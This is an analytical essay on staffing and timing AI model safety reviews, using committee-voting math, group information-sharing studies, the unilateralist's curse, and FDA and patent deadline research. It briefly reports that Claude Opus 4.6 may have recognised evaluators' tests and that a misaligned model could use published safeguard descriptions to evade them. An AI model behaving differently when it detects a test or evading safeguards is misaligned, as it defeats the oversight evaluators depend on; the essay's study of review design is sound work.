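These cases are a poor guide to how often haste causes disasters, because people investigate disasters but seldom investigate hurried decisions that turned out well. If managers rushed 90% of launches and rushing made no difference to safety, about 90% of disasters would still follow a rushed decision. Investigators would find a deadline, tired people and an overruled warning in each of these, and readers would conclude that the rush was to blame. To find out whether it was, they would need to compare how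 often rushed and unrushed launches succeeded.

The argument on the Challenger call had the same weakness. It relied largely on two flights that had come back with soot behind an O-ring, one launched in cold weather and one in warm. Judging whether cold makes damage more likely also requires the launch temperatures of the undamaged flights.

Famous successes are also selected for their outcomes. Kelsey's long review is famous because thalidomide turned out to be so harmful. A reviewer who spent 18 months asking reasonable questions about a safe and useful drug would not have received a medal, and nobody would have counted the patients who went without the drug. Kennedy's six days of deliberation might look like indecision if the blockade had failed. Swine flu shows how much these judgments depend on luck. If the pandemic had arrived that autumn, historians might now praise Sencer for forcing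 a decision in two weeks.

Even the record of a disaster can be incomplete. According to the Online Ethics Center, the commission learned about the Challenger call from Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had argued against the launch. Partly because of him, there is an hour-by-hour account of how NASA decided on its 25th shuttle flight. Measuring how much the deadline contributed would require similar accounts of the 24 earlier flights, including any that returned safely after a manager overruled an engineer's objection.

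## How many people does it take to find a serious fault and to stop a release?

The engineers on the *Challenger* call had already identified the danger, and the launch went ahead because the people with authority overruled them. A review of an AI model can also fail because nobody finds a serious fault, even though executives would be willing to stop the release if they knew about it. Extra people help with both problems. Only one reviewer needs to find the fault, whereas the decision depends on how the company combines several people's judgments.

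### Finding the fault

Suppose that *n* reviewers examine a model separately and that each has a probability *p* of catching a particular serious fault. They all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.3, one reviewer finds the fault 30% of the time, a group of five finds it 83% of the time, and a group of twenty finds it 99.9% of the time.

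The formula assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, but reviewers often miss things for the same reason. They may use the same published tests or have the same training. Claude Opus 4.6 may have recognised the tests of both Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and another evaluator with similar tests would have had the same problem.

Now suppose a fifth of serious faults lie where none of the reviewers look. Each reviewer still catches 30% of all serious faults, or 37.5% of those they can find. The chance that n reviewers find a given fault becomes 0.8 × (1 − 0.625ⁿ).

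| Reviewers | Chance of finding the fault, independent misses | Chance if a fifth of faults lie where nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 72% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% |
| 20 | 99.9% | Just under 80% |

However many reviewers of this kind the company hires, they can't find more than 80% of the faults. A sixth reviewer adds about 3 percentage points to the share found by the first five. If the company instead hires someone who looks only in the places the others neglect, and who catches 30% of the faults there, that person adds 6 points. The gain would be the same on a team of twenty.

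The one-fifth is invented, and a real company can't easily measure its own figure. If five reviewers keep reporting the same faults, they may have found nearly everything or they may share a blind spot, and the company can't tell which from the overlap alone. It is safer to add someone who works differently, such as a biologist who runs uplift trials when the other reviewers write automated tests. The thalidomide review had a similar mix of skills.

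Simulations of juries also support a preference for variety. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, from the Computational Model Library, describes a model in which diverse jurors do better when different groups hold different information, partly because they repeat each other less. If one group has especially strong evidence, the jury may need members of that group to reach the right verdict. An AI company might be in this position if only its security staff understood a fault.

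More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of reporting a serious fault in a sound model, twenty reviewers will produce at least one false report 64% of the time. A company that let any reviewer stop a release would then hold back most of its sound models. This is a good reason to let many people report faults but have somebody else judge the reports.

### Findings that never reach the group

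Reviewers who find different faults still have to tell each other about them. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested how well groups do this by asking 228 students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president.

Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the rest were neutral. In some groups, every student read all the attributes. In the others, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each student. The four students together still had all the information, and the experimenters had told them that other members might know things they didn't.

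When everyone had read everything, 83% of the 18 groups chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups in which the good points were divided among the members.

Discussion slightly reduced support for A, although each student could have told the others two new things in A's favour, which should have closed this gap. In the groups designed to favour B, the share of students preferring B rose from 61% to 75% after discussion. Students also remembered more of the winner's good points after talking, although most of them had already read those points.

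Stasser and Titus attribute this to two biases. Four people are more likely to mention a fact that all four know than a fact that only one knows, and people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. Groups therefore seldom abandoned their first choice. Of the 31 groups that began with at least three members favoring one candidate, 30 chose that candidate.

The experiment's result could easily recur in a release meeting. Suppose four reviewers have all seen the same good safety scores, and each has also seen two worrying transcripts that the others haven't. Each may think two transcripts aren't enough to delay a launch. Eight might be enough, but the group will learn there are eight only if everyone mentions theirs.

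In a 2012 meta-analysis, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 experiments on this problem from 25 years of research. Their conclusions concerned information coverage, meaning how much of the available information a group discusses. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, give a reason to focus on coverage. They asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A long meeting about the safety scores would therefore do little to improve the decision if the group didn't discuss the eight transcripts.

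All of this evidence comes from people who had little at stake and had just learned the facts. A professional who found a dangerous fault would probably remember it better than a student remembers a candidate's hobbies. But professionals can have reasons to keep quiet that the students didn't have, such as a manager who wants the launch to go ahead.

Initial disagreement doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Stasser and Titus split the members of some groups between B and C, expecting the argument to bring out A's merits, but these groups chose A no more often than the others. All seven of the groups that chose A without full information had, by chance, started with at least two members who already preferred him. However, *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a blog summary of later research, lists disagreement as something that helps groups share more. Both findings can hold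 if the effect depends on what people disagree about. For example, two executives who argue over whether to launch on Tuesday or Thursday are unlikely to discover that they shouldn't launch at all.

According to the same summary, group members share more of what only they know when they try to recall the relevant information before meeting. A company could go further by having every reviewer write down all their findings and giving the full list to everyone who decides. This would be closer to the condition in which 83% of groups chose correctly.

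Whether the reviewers know each other also matters. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify a suspect from a set of clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups in which at least two people knew each other did best when each member had some clues the others lacked. The strangers mostly combined their opinions, while the other groups pooled their information. External evaluators who first meet the company's staff at the release meeting may therefore vote without sharing what only they know.

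### How many people should have to approve?

Once the findings are on the table, the company still needs a rule for acting on them. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how different rules turn individual errors into an organisation's errors. Suppose that *n* people vote and a project needs at least *k* approvals. If each person approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the project goes ahead is

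the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. The calculation has to be done twice, since people approve good projects more often than bad ones.

Suppose each decider approves a harmful model with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. The last two columns of the table apply the cost formula from the first section, assuming that 5% of models are harmful and a false refusal costs 10. The cost of a false approval is 100 in one column and 1,000 in the other.

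| Rule | Approves a harmful model | Approves a safe model | Expected cost, false approval = 100 | Expected cost, false approval = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 20% | 90% | 1.95 | 10.95 |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 99.9% | 2.45 | 24.41 |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% | 0.79 | 5.47 |
| All three | 0.8% | 72.9% | 2.61 | 2.97 |
| Six of nine | 0.3% | 99.2% | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Requiring two votes out of three leads to fewer false approvals and fewer false refusals than a single decider, because the other two people can outvote one person's mistake. Requiring all three votes almost eliminates false approvals, but it holds back more than a quarter of safe models. Among the three-person rules, majority is best when the loss from a false approval is set at 100, and unanimity is best when it is set at 1,000. With these error rates, unanimity becomes the better choice once a false approval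 is about 48 times as bad as a false refusal. That might be true of publishing a dangerous model's weights, but it is less likely for a trial with ten partners.

Sah and Stiglitz prove this more generally. A majority is the right rule when people are as likely to approve a bad project as to refuse a good one, and approving everything would break even on average. A company should require more than a majority when its deciders are more likely to approve a bad project than to refuse a good one, and approving everything would lose on average. A larger committee should require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added.

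Requiring six votes out of nine does better than every three-person rule in the table. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a large enough committee could make perfect decisions, as long as the required share of votes lies between the rates at which people approve bad and good projects. Organisations don't do this because each extra member takes time to evaluate the project. The costs in the table omit that time.

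A hierarchy of three saves some reviews because each level reviews a project only if the level below has approved it. It therefore approves exactly the projects that a unanimous committee of three would. With the numbers above, most models are safe and pass the lower levels, so a hierarchy still needs about 2.6 reviews per model, compared with the committee's 3. Its reviewers also have to work one after another, and the small saving isn't worth the extra time if the launch date is fixed.

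Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a polyarchy if any one person's approval is enough. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), they judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. This is reasonable for an economy, where an inventor whom one firm rejects can try another, and a bad product mostly costs its backers money. The case for polyarchy is weaker for a model that can help someone attack a third party, because the people who approve it don't bear most of the loss.

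### When the deciders share a mistake

The committee's advantage depends on its members making different mistakes. Suppose that half the time the members all vote the same way because they rely on the same misleading or reassuring summary, and that they judge independently the other half. Each member still approves 20% of harmful models. Requiring two of three members to approve a release now lets through 15.2% of harmful models, requiring all three lets through 10.4%, and requiring six of nine lets through 10.2%. No larger committee or stricter rule gets below 10%, because when the members all vote the same way, they approve 20% of harmful models regardless of the committee's size or rule.

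The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, the best-known argument for large groups, also assumes that members' errors are independent. It applies to a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. If every member has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

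But if misleading evidence makes each member 60% likely to be wrong, a majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, explains that a secret ballot doesn't make errors independent, because people who can't copy each other's votes have still heard the same witnesses and learned the same methods. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as such a jury grows, the majority's reliability approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If one in ten reassuring test reports came from a model that had recognised the test, a thousand executives reading those reports could not correct the error.

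The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally competent. Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time shares the decision with two colleagues who are each right 55% of the time. If all three judge independently and the majority decides, they will be right only about 70% of the time, because the colleagues can outvote the expert. The company would do better to let the expert decide and use the colleagues to look for faults. But this works only if the company knows who the expert is, and people can be confident about that and still be wrong. A larger group gives some protection against choosing the wrong person.

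Even where large groups help, the benefit soon levels off. Simulations in *Inquiry and deliberation in judicial systems* (2016) suggest that a jury gains very little from having more than 12 to 15 members. The same work advises against requiring more than a simple majority, but that advice probably shouldn't apply to irreversible releases.

### Five companies that can each say yes

A company's careful vote on a release doesn't bind its competitors. Suppose five companies can each release a model with the same dangerous ability, and each would wrongly decide to release it with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of several reviewers finds a fault, except that here a single release does harm.

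*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. In its model, several people estimate the value of the same action, and each acts if their own estimate is positive. Nobody is selfish, and their estimates aren't biased. But the most optimistic person determines what happens, and the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value by more as the group grows. If one person would mistakenly take a harmful action 16% of the time, the chance that at least one of four people takes it is about 50%.

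One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other landowners could have introduced rabbits earlier, but their restraint didn't help because it took only one person to do it.

The 67% figure holds only if the companies decide independently. Competition could raise the chance of a release, because a company that expects a rival to release anyway has less reason to hold back. Similar judgment would lower it, to 20% if all five companies always reached the same conclusion. Shared opinions therefore reduce the curse, even though they make a committee less effective.

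Better decisions inside each company also help. With the error rates used above, if each of the five companies required two of three votes to release, the chance that at least one released the harmful model would fall from 67% to 42%. If each required all three votes, the chance would fall to about 4%, but each company would then refuse more than a quarter of its safe models. Even with that unanimous rule at the five companies, adding a sixth company with a single optimistic decider would raise the chance of a harmful release to about 23%.

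The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a release. Suppose a company gives five people a veto and each independently refuses a safe model 10% of the time. At least one of them will block a safe model 41% of the time, though a harmful model will almost never get through. Adding people therefore makes a release more likely if each can approve it alone and less likely if each can block it alone, even if everyone's judgment is equally good. A company that announces it has "involved more people" in its decisions could mean either. It can reduce the harm from mistaken vetoes by letting each person order another test instead of permanently refusing the release.

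Bostrom and colleagues generally advise people in this situation to hold back. Those who could act might hold a majority vote and accept the result. If they can't communicate, each could require a higher expected benefit before acting, and raise that requirement further the more of them there are. Either remedy would be hard to apply to AI companies. A company that wants to release has little reason to join a vote it expects to lose, and a vote among developers would exclude everyone else the release might harm.

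Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection themselves, that much progress came from people who acted against the opinion of their peers. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, uses this concession to argue that such acts usually do good. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better, and that older societies discouraged independent action so strongly that encouraging it may have helped. The objection applies more strongly to disclosing a danger than to releasing a dangerous model. A company can let any employee report a fault outside the usual channels and still restrict who can publish the model's weights.

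### Committees that stop paying attention

All the committee figures above assume that people judge as carefully in a group as they would alone. There is good reason to doubt this, because one member's vote often won't change the outcome, and a busy executive could reasonably conclude that somebody else will catch the problem. In a committee of three that needs two votes to approve, one member's vote on a harmful model changes the outcome only if the other two disagree with each other, which happens 32% of the time. If approval must be unanimous, it matters only if both others approve, which happens 4% of the time. When six out of nine must approve, it matters less than 1% of the time.

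A small loss of attention can cancel the benefit of having three people vote. If sharing the decision makes each member approve 29% of harmful models instead of 20%, requiring two of three votes to approve a release stops no more of those models than one careful person would. Requiring all three votes keeps its advantage until each member approves about 58%.

Sah and Stiglitz deal with part of this problem. They show that members who vote strategically to offset each other's mistakes will still follow their own evidence if it is right more often than not about both good and bad projects. But these members get their evidence without effort, whereas a real decider has to choose whether to read a 200-page report. Sah and Stiglitz also remark that the more important a decision is, the more approvals it needs and the less each person matters, which they think may explain why even people in senior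 positions feel powerless.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a single named owner for each decision, which addresses the dilution of responsibility but removes the committee's ability to outvote one person's mistake. A company can keep some of both benefits by requiring each member to submit a signed verdict with reasons before seeing anyone else's, and by making each member answerable for a different part of the evidence. If only one member has to vouch for the cybersecurity results, that member can't assume that someone else has read them.

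Early written verdicts also help keep committees from talking themselves into agreement. Discussion gives each member more information, as *Jury Theorems* explains, but it also makes their reasons more alike. If members write their verdicts before they talk, the company has a record of who had doubts before the most senior person spoke. On the *Challenger* call, such a record would have preserved Boisjoly's and Thompson's objections.

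A company can also appoint someone to argue against the release. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment with groups whose members held different information, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. Their members also got on worse, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the evidence that most members hold points more strongly to the wrong answer, which is when a devil's advocate would be most useful. The appointed critic would also need access to the worrying transcripts, because the reassuring summary alone provides little evidence for an objection.

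## How long does a review need to last?

More reviewers can find a fault sooner, but they can't finish a review in an afternoon, because some steps must wait for others. Engineers can't repair a safeguard until someone has broken it, and nobody can test the repair until they have finished. How long a review should last depends on which of these steps it includes and on when another day of testing stops being worth the delay.

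### The steps and how long they take

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, includes some of the few published timings. The Forum is an industry body for companies that build frontier models, and the report describes how they check for dangerous capabilities.

The quickest way to review a new model is to compare its scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe enough. The tests are mostly automated and take days. If the new model scores too well for this comparison to work, testers can look for a particular skill that attackers need but lack, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks once testers have the model, or longer if a finding needs follow-up. The most realistic check is an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a long stretch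 of a simulated attack. The Forum gives no duration for these trials, but calls them extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically instead of before every release.

These timings date from April 2025 and cover only part of a review. The Forum left out tests of new safeguards, tests for misalignment and the work of outside evaluators.

Outside evaluators probably need more than a couple of weeks if the existing tests don't suit the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can use ready-made tests and simple prompts, but they usually lack time to design or adapt tests or rerun failed ones. More time can also correct false alarms, since evaluators who repeat a test may discover that an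 alarming result was a mistake. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so their longer reviews also contain more hours of expert work. Hiring more people for the same number of days might therefore provide some of the same benefit.

A dash in the table means that neither the Forum nor Charnock and colleagues give a duration. The last two columns are judgements about what each step involves.

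| Step | Published duration | Would more people shorten it? | Would automation shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up accounts, security and computers | – | A little | A little |
| Run existing tests | Days | A little | Yes, and it largely has |
| Adapt or build tests | Usually more than three weeks | Yes, if the review needs several tests | Partly |
| Draw out the model's full ability | A few days to a couple of weeks, including analysis | Yes, because they can try different methods | Partly |
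| Run long tasks | – | Only by running several tasks at once | Only if the model works faster |
| Analyse the results | Included in the figure for drawing out ability | Up to a point | Partly, but someone has to check the analysis |
| Fix faults | – | Sometimes | Partly |
| Test again | – | Yes | Yes for known attacks, less so for new ones |

There is no obvious point at which testers have drawn out a model's full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports Apollo Research's observation that models that fail a task without any tools often succeed once testers give them better ones. A model that fails on the second day of a review could therefore succeed on the tenth. Stelling and colleagues quote a safety framework whose developer uses the best available tools and still treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers usually stop because they have run out of time or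 ideas, and a good report would include the reason.

Long tasks are also hard to speed up because each step depends on earlier ones. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which a model attempts something that would take a person days or weeks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer). The model may work much faster than a person, but twenty evaluators can't divide a single attempt among themselves. People may also have to help when the model gets stuck on something irrelevant to the test, and to review closely what it did.

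According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), repeating all of a developer's tests also takes substantial time and computing power, so assessors more often repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. This is sensible, but it means assessors use the developer's results to decide what to repeat, and they would not choose a faulty test that gave a reassuringly low score.

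### Trading people for days

Suppose that a review contains 40 person-days of work that any number of people can share, plus 10 days of steps that have to happen one after another. With *n* people it takes

10 + 40/*n* days

A review takes five people 18 days and twenty people 12 days. No number of people could finish it in less than ten days.

Real teams take longer than this because they have to coordinate. If each member adds a tenth of a day of meetings and handovers to the review, a team of twenty finishes fastest, in 14 days, and a team of forty takes 15.

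A company can often save more time by shortening the ten days of sequential work. If five of those days go to arranging contracts, accounts and software, and the company does this before the model is ready, five people can finish 13 days after receiving it. That is almost as fast as the team of twenty without the preparation, and much cheaper. The Forum reports that developers typically arrange testers' access and computing power in advance. It also recommends reviewing the design of tests early enough to change them.

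Automation shortens a review most when it speeds up the steps that other work has to wait for. If software halves the 40 person-days, a team of five saves four days but a team of twenty saves only one. Halving the ten sequential days saves five days for either team. A developer with plenty of staff therefore gains little from faster benchmarks if its testers are still waiting for a repair.

Evaluators can also learn more in the same time if the company gives them more access and information. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators need fewer samples to get reliable results if they can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Documents about the model's training and earlier tests can help too, but evaluators with only a week may not have time to read them.

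### The chance of finding a hidden fault

Even after all the planned steps, a fault may still be hidden. Suppose that one exists and reviewers find it at a constant rate of 5% a day. After *t* days, the chance that they have found it is

1 − e^(−0.05*t*)

A review that finds no faults is also evidence that there are none. The last column of the table assumes that before testing there was a 10% chance of a serious fault.

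| Days of searching | Chance of having found an existing fault | Chance that a fault remains if nobody has found one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 7.3% |
| 14 | 50% | 5.2% |
| 30 | 78% | 2.4% |
| 60 | 95% | 0.6% |

Reviewers find half of such faults in the first two weeks. A second month of review raises the chance of finding a given fault by only 17 percentage points, because reviewers have probably found it already.

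These are days spent searching, and they exclude time spent setting up accounts and software. If set-up takes the first five days, a seven-day review leaves two days for searching and has about a 10% chance of finding the fault. Doubling such a short review to fourteen days leaves nine days for searching and more than triples the chance, to 36%.

The 5% rate is invented, and keeping it constant is a simplification. Easy faults turn up first, so the rate for the remaining faults probably falls as the review goes on, though it can rise suddenly when someone builds a better test. Adding people can also raise it. A team that searches twice as fast has the same chance of finding a fault after 15 days as the original team has after 30, but the extra people have to look in different places. Some faults may appear only after millions of people use the model, and running the same tests for longer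 or with a larger team would not find them.

### When another day is not worth it

To decide when to stop, reviewers can compare what one more day is likely to gain with what it costs. Let *q* be the chance that a fault remains, *d* the daily rate of discovery, *L* the loss the fault would cause and *C* the cost of a day's delay. Another day has a chance of about *q* × *d* of finding the fault and preventing the loss. The review should therefore continue while

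*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*

As long as nobody finds anything, *q* falls every day, so once a day is no longer worth its cost, later days won't be either. If *p* is the chance of a fault before testing starts, the value of *q* after *t* days without a discovery is

*q* = *p*e^(−*dt*) / (*p*e^(−*dt*) + 1 − *p*)

Setting *q* × *d* × *L* equal to *C* and solving for *t* gives the length of the review:

*t* = (1/*d*) × ln[*p*/(1 − *p*) × (*dL*/*C* − 1)]

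If the first day already costs more than it is likely to gain, the company should release at once.

The loss is easiest to measure in days of delay, which makes *C* equal to 1. Suppose the initial probability of a fault is 10% and the discovery rate is 5% a day. If the fault would do as much harm as 100 days of delay, the first day of searching is worth 10% × 5% × 100, or half a day of delay, so the company should release the model immediately. If the harm equals 1,000 days, the first day is worth five days of delay, and searching remains worthwhile for about 34 days, when the chance of a fault has fallen to 2%. If the harm equals 10,000 days, searching remains worthwhile for about 80 days.

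All of these inputs are assumptions. The next table changes the initial probability or the rate of discovery and keeps the other as before.

| Loss, in days of delay | 10% chance of a fault, 5% found per day | 1% chance of a fault | 30% chance of a fault | 10% found per day | 1% found per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 days | 0 days | 11 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 1,000 | 34 days | 0 days | 61 days | 24 days | 0 days |
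| 10,000 | 80 days | 32 days | 107 days | 47 days | 240 days |

A company's estimate of the loss can be rough. Halving a large loss shortens the search by about 14 days, so a company that can't decide whether the loss equals 5,000 or 10,000 days of delay should still plan for at least two months of testing. Being wrong about the chance of a fault can matter more. If the loss is 1,000 days, someone who thinks the chance is 1% would release immediately, while someone who thinks it is 30% would search for two months. So an incremental update and a model with surprising new abilities shouldn't automatically get the same review. If testers see something alarming halfway through, they should raise their estimate of the chance of a fault and extend the review.

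A slow search has to go on for eight months when the loss is 10,000 days, but it isn't worth starting when the loss is 1,000 days, because it finds faults too rarely to justify the wait. The fault is just as likely to exist, though, and the company still has to decide whether to release a model with a 10% chance of having it. It might do better to build a faster test, add a safeguard that works against many possible faults, or give the model only to people it can supervise.

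The rule also assumes that finding a fault prevents the whole loss. If the company could repair only half the damage, a loss of 1,000 days would count as 500, and the search would last about 20 days instead of 34. Being able to withdraw a model after release also shortens the search, because it reduces how much loss a longer review can prevent. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, though, being able to change a deployment quickly helps mainly with harm that grows gradually and does little against sudden, severe harm.

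The most important factor is who bears the loss. A company that expects to bear only a tenth of a 1,000-day loss would count it as 100 days and release at once, although 34 days of testing would be better for society as a whole. Its managers could calculate correctly and still release far too early. They might also give a lot of weight to missing a conference or sales season, even if customers would hardly notice the delay.

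### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The rates in these examples are invented, but the law professors Frakes and Wasserman (2017) have measured what happens when real reviewers get less time. Their paper, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studies the US Patent Office. An application can take several years, but an examiner spends only about nineteen hours on it. The office allows examiners fewer hours per application as they rise through the pay grades, and those in the highest grade studied get about half as much time as those in the lowest.

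Frakes and Wasserman followed examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications from 2002 to 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so promoted examiners didn't simply receive better inventions. Some promotions and pay rises left review time unchanged, which helped separate the effect of time from that of seniority. When review time fell by about half, the share of applications examiners granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points.

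Many of the extra patents were probably mistakes. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also rejected fewer applications as obvious, and those rejections take especially long because examiners have to combine several earlier documents. The applications they approved were less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. Frakes and Wasserman still have to assume that examiners with enough time usually reach the right answer. They later estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

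Time pressure pushed the examiners towards approval because an examiner who can't state a reason to refuse a patent has to grant it. Frakes and Wasserman therefore expected a lack of time to cause more wrong approvals, rather than errors in both directions. Approval is the default in much the same way at a company with a fixed launch date, since a reviewer who runs out of time has no finding that could stop the release. It was also the default in the thalidomide review, where Merrell could have started selling the drug if the FDA hadn't objected within sixty days. But Kelsey could restart the sixty days by explaining what was missing from the application. How long a review needs to last depends partly on what happens if the reviewers haven't finished by the deadline.

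### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Deadlines also affect the FDA's reviews of new drugs. In 2008 the agency aimed to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later.

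The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the study's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the study had few other drugs to compare them with, and errors in a few dates could have changed the result.

Carpenter and different colleagues (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) again found that decisions piled up just before deadlines, and that approvals made then led to more market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. This makes the original result less likely to be a fluke, though confirmation by researchers unconnected to the first study would be more convincing.

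The difficulty of the drugs, rather than haste, could explain this. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them reach the deadline, and they may also be more dangerous however carefully the FDA examines them. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) provides some evidence against this explanation by looking at dates unrelated to any particular drug. Approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. According to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), about 20% of approvals come in the December surges, whereas an even spread would put about 8% in that month. Drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators rushed most. Regulators might still leave their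 hardest cases until the end of the year, but it is harder to see why they would also leave them until the end of each month.

None of these studies shows that a longer review is always safer. A drug that the FDA approves just before a ten-month deadline has been reviewed for nearly ten months, about twice as long as one it approves in the fifth month. The danger seems to come from having to finish by a set date while questions remain unanswered. A company that doubled its review period but kept a fixed launch date could have the same problem a few weeks later.

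Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies in the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. Regulators could be required to spread approvals more evenly, or they could put some drugs from the busiest periods in a "holding tank" for another review before final approval. An AI company could use the second remedy when it rushes to finish testing before a conference. It could announce the model there but have a new group of reviewers check the results before anyone outside the company gets access.

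### What slow approval costs

Deadlines also brought drugs to patients sooner. KFF Health News cites a fall in average review time from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. If a drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, getting it to patients 14 months earlier saves nearly 1,200 people. If faster reviews also let through another drug that kills 500 people before its withdrawal, patients as a whole are still better off. But if the first drug works no better than one they can already buy, approving it earlier saves almost nobody, and the 500 deaths leave patients worse off overall.

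A regulator's speed therefore can't by itself show whether it is too slow. *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), a report by the campaign group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, argues that the FDA has become much more restrictive over the past ten years, citing a growing share of rejections that rose sharply from 2024 to 2025. Patients may have badly needed some of the rejected drugs, but the share would also rise if companies submitted weaker applications. To measure the harm, researchers would need to estimate what each delayed drug would have done for patients and what those patients used in the meantime.

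The harm done by delaying an AI model varies in the same way. If customers already have a model that is nearly as good, another week of testing hurts them little, even if the company loses many sales. The delay is more serious if the model would help hospitals or let defenders find security holes before attackers do. If each day of delay did ten times as much harm and the possible loss stayed the same, that loss would equal 1,000 days of delay instead of 10,000, and the search in the earlier example would shrink from 80 days to 34.

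## Can more people be informed without leaking secrets?

A more thorough review can cause leaks as well as delay. Extra reviewers have to learn things the company wants to keep from competitors, thieves and sometimes the public, so the company has a reason to involve as few people as possible.

### What secrecy protects

The weights are usually a developer's most valuable secret. A thief who copies them gets a finished model without paying to train it, and can then remove its safeguards. Training methods are easier to leak, because a reviewer can remember them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. By their account, someone at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used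 it to reach Capital One's banking data. Evaluators can be targets too. METR's *Updates* mention two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Published test results can also help attackers. If a report shows that a model gives good advice on one step in making a virus, attackers learn which model to use for that step. Al-Qaeda reportedly started exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use published descriptions of safeguards to evade them. They also warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors might feel they had to make the same shift.

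Some information can move share prices. Anthropic went public in November 2026. On November 30 it announced that it had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, perhaps for other reasons. An evaluator who knew of such a delay in advance could trade on it or tip off a friend. Anthropic's evaluators must therefore not own its shares, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

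These are good reasons for secrecy, but they apply to different information, and few reviewers need all of it. For example, a biologist judging an uplift trial doesn't need the model weights or the launch date.

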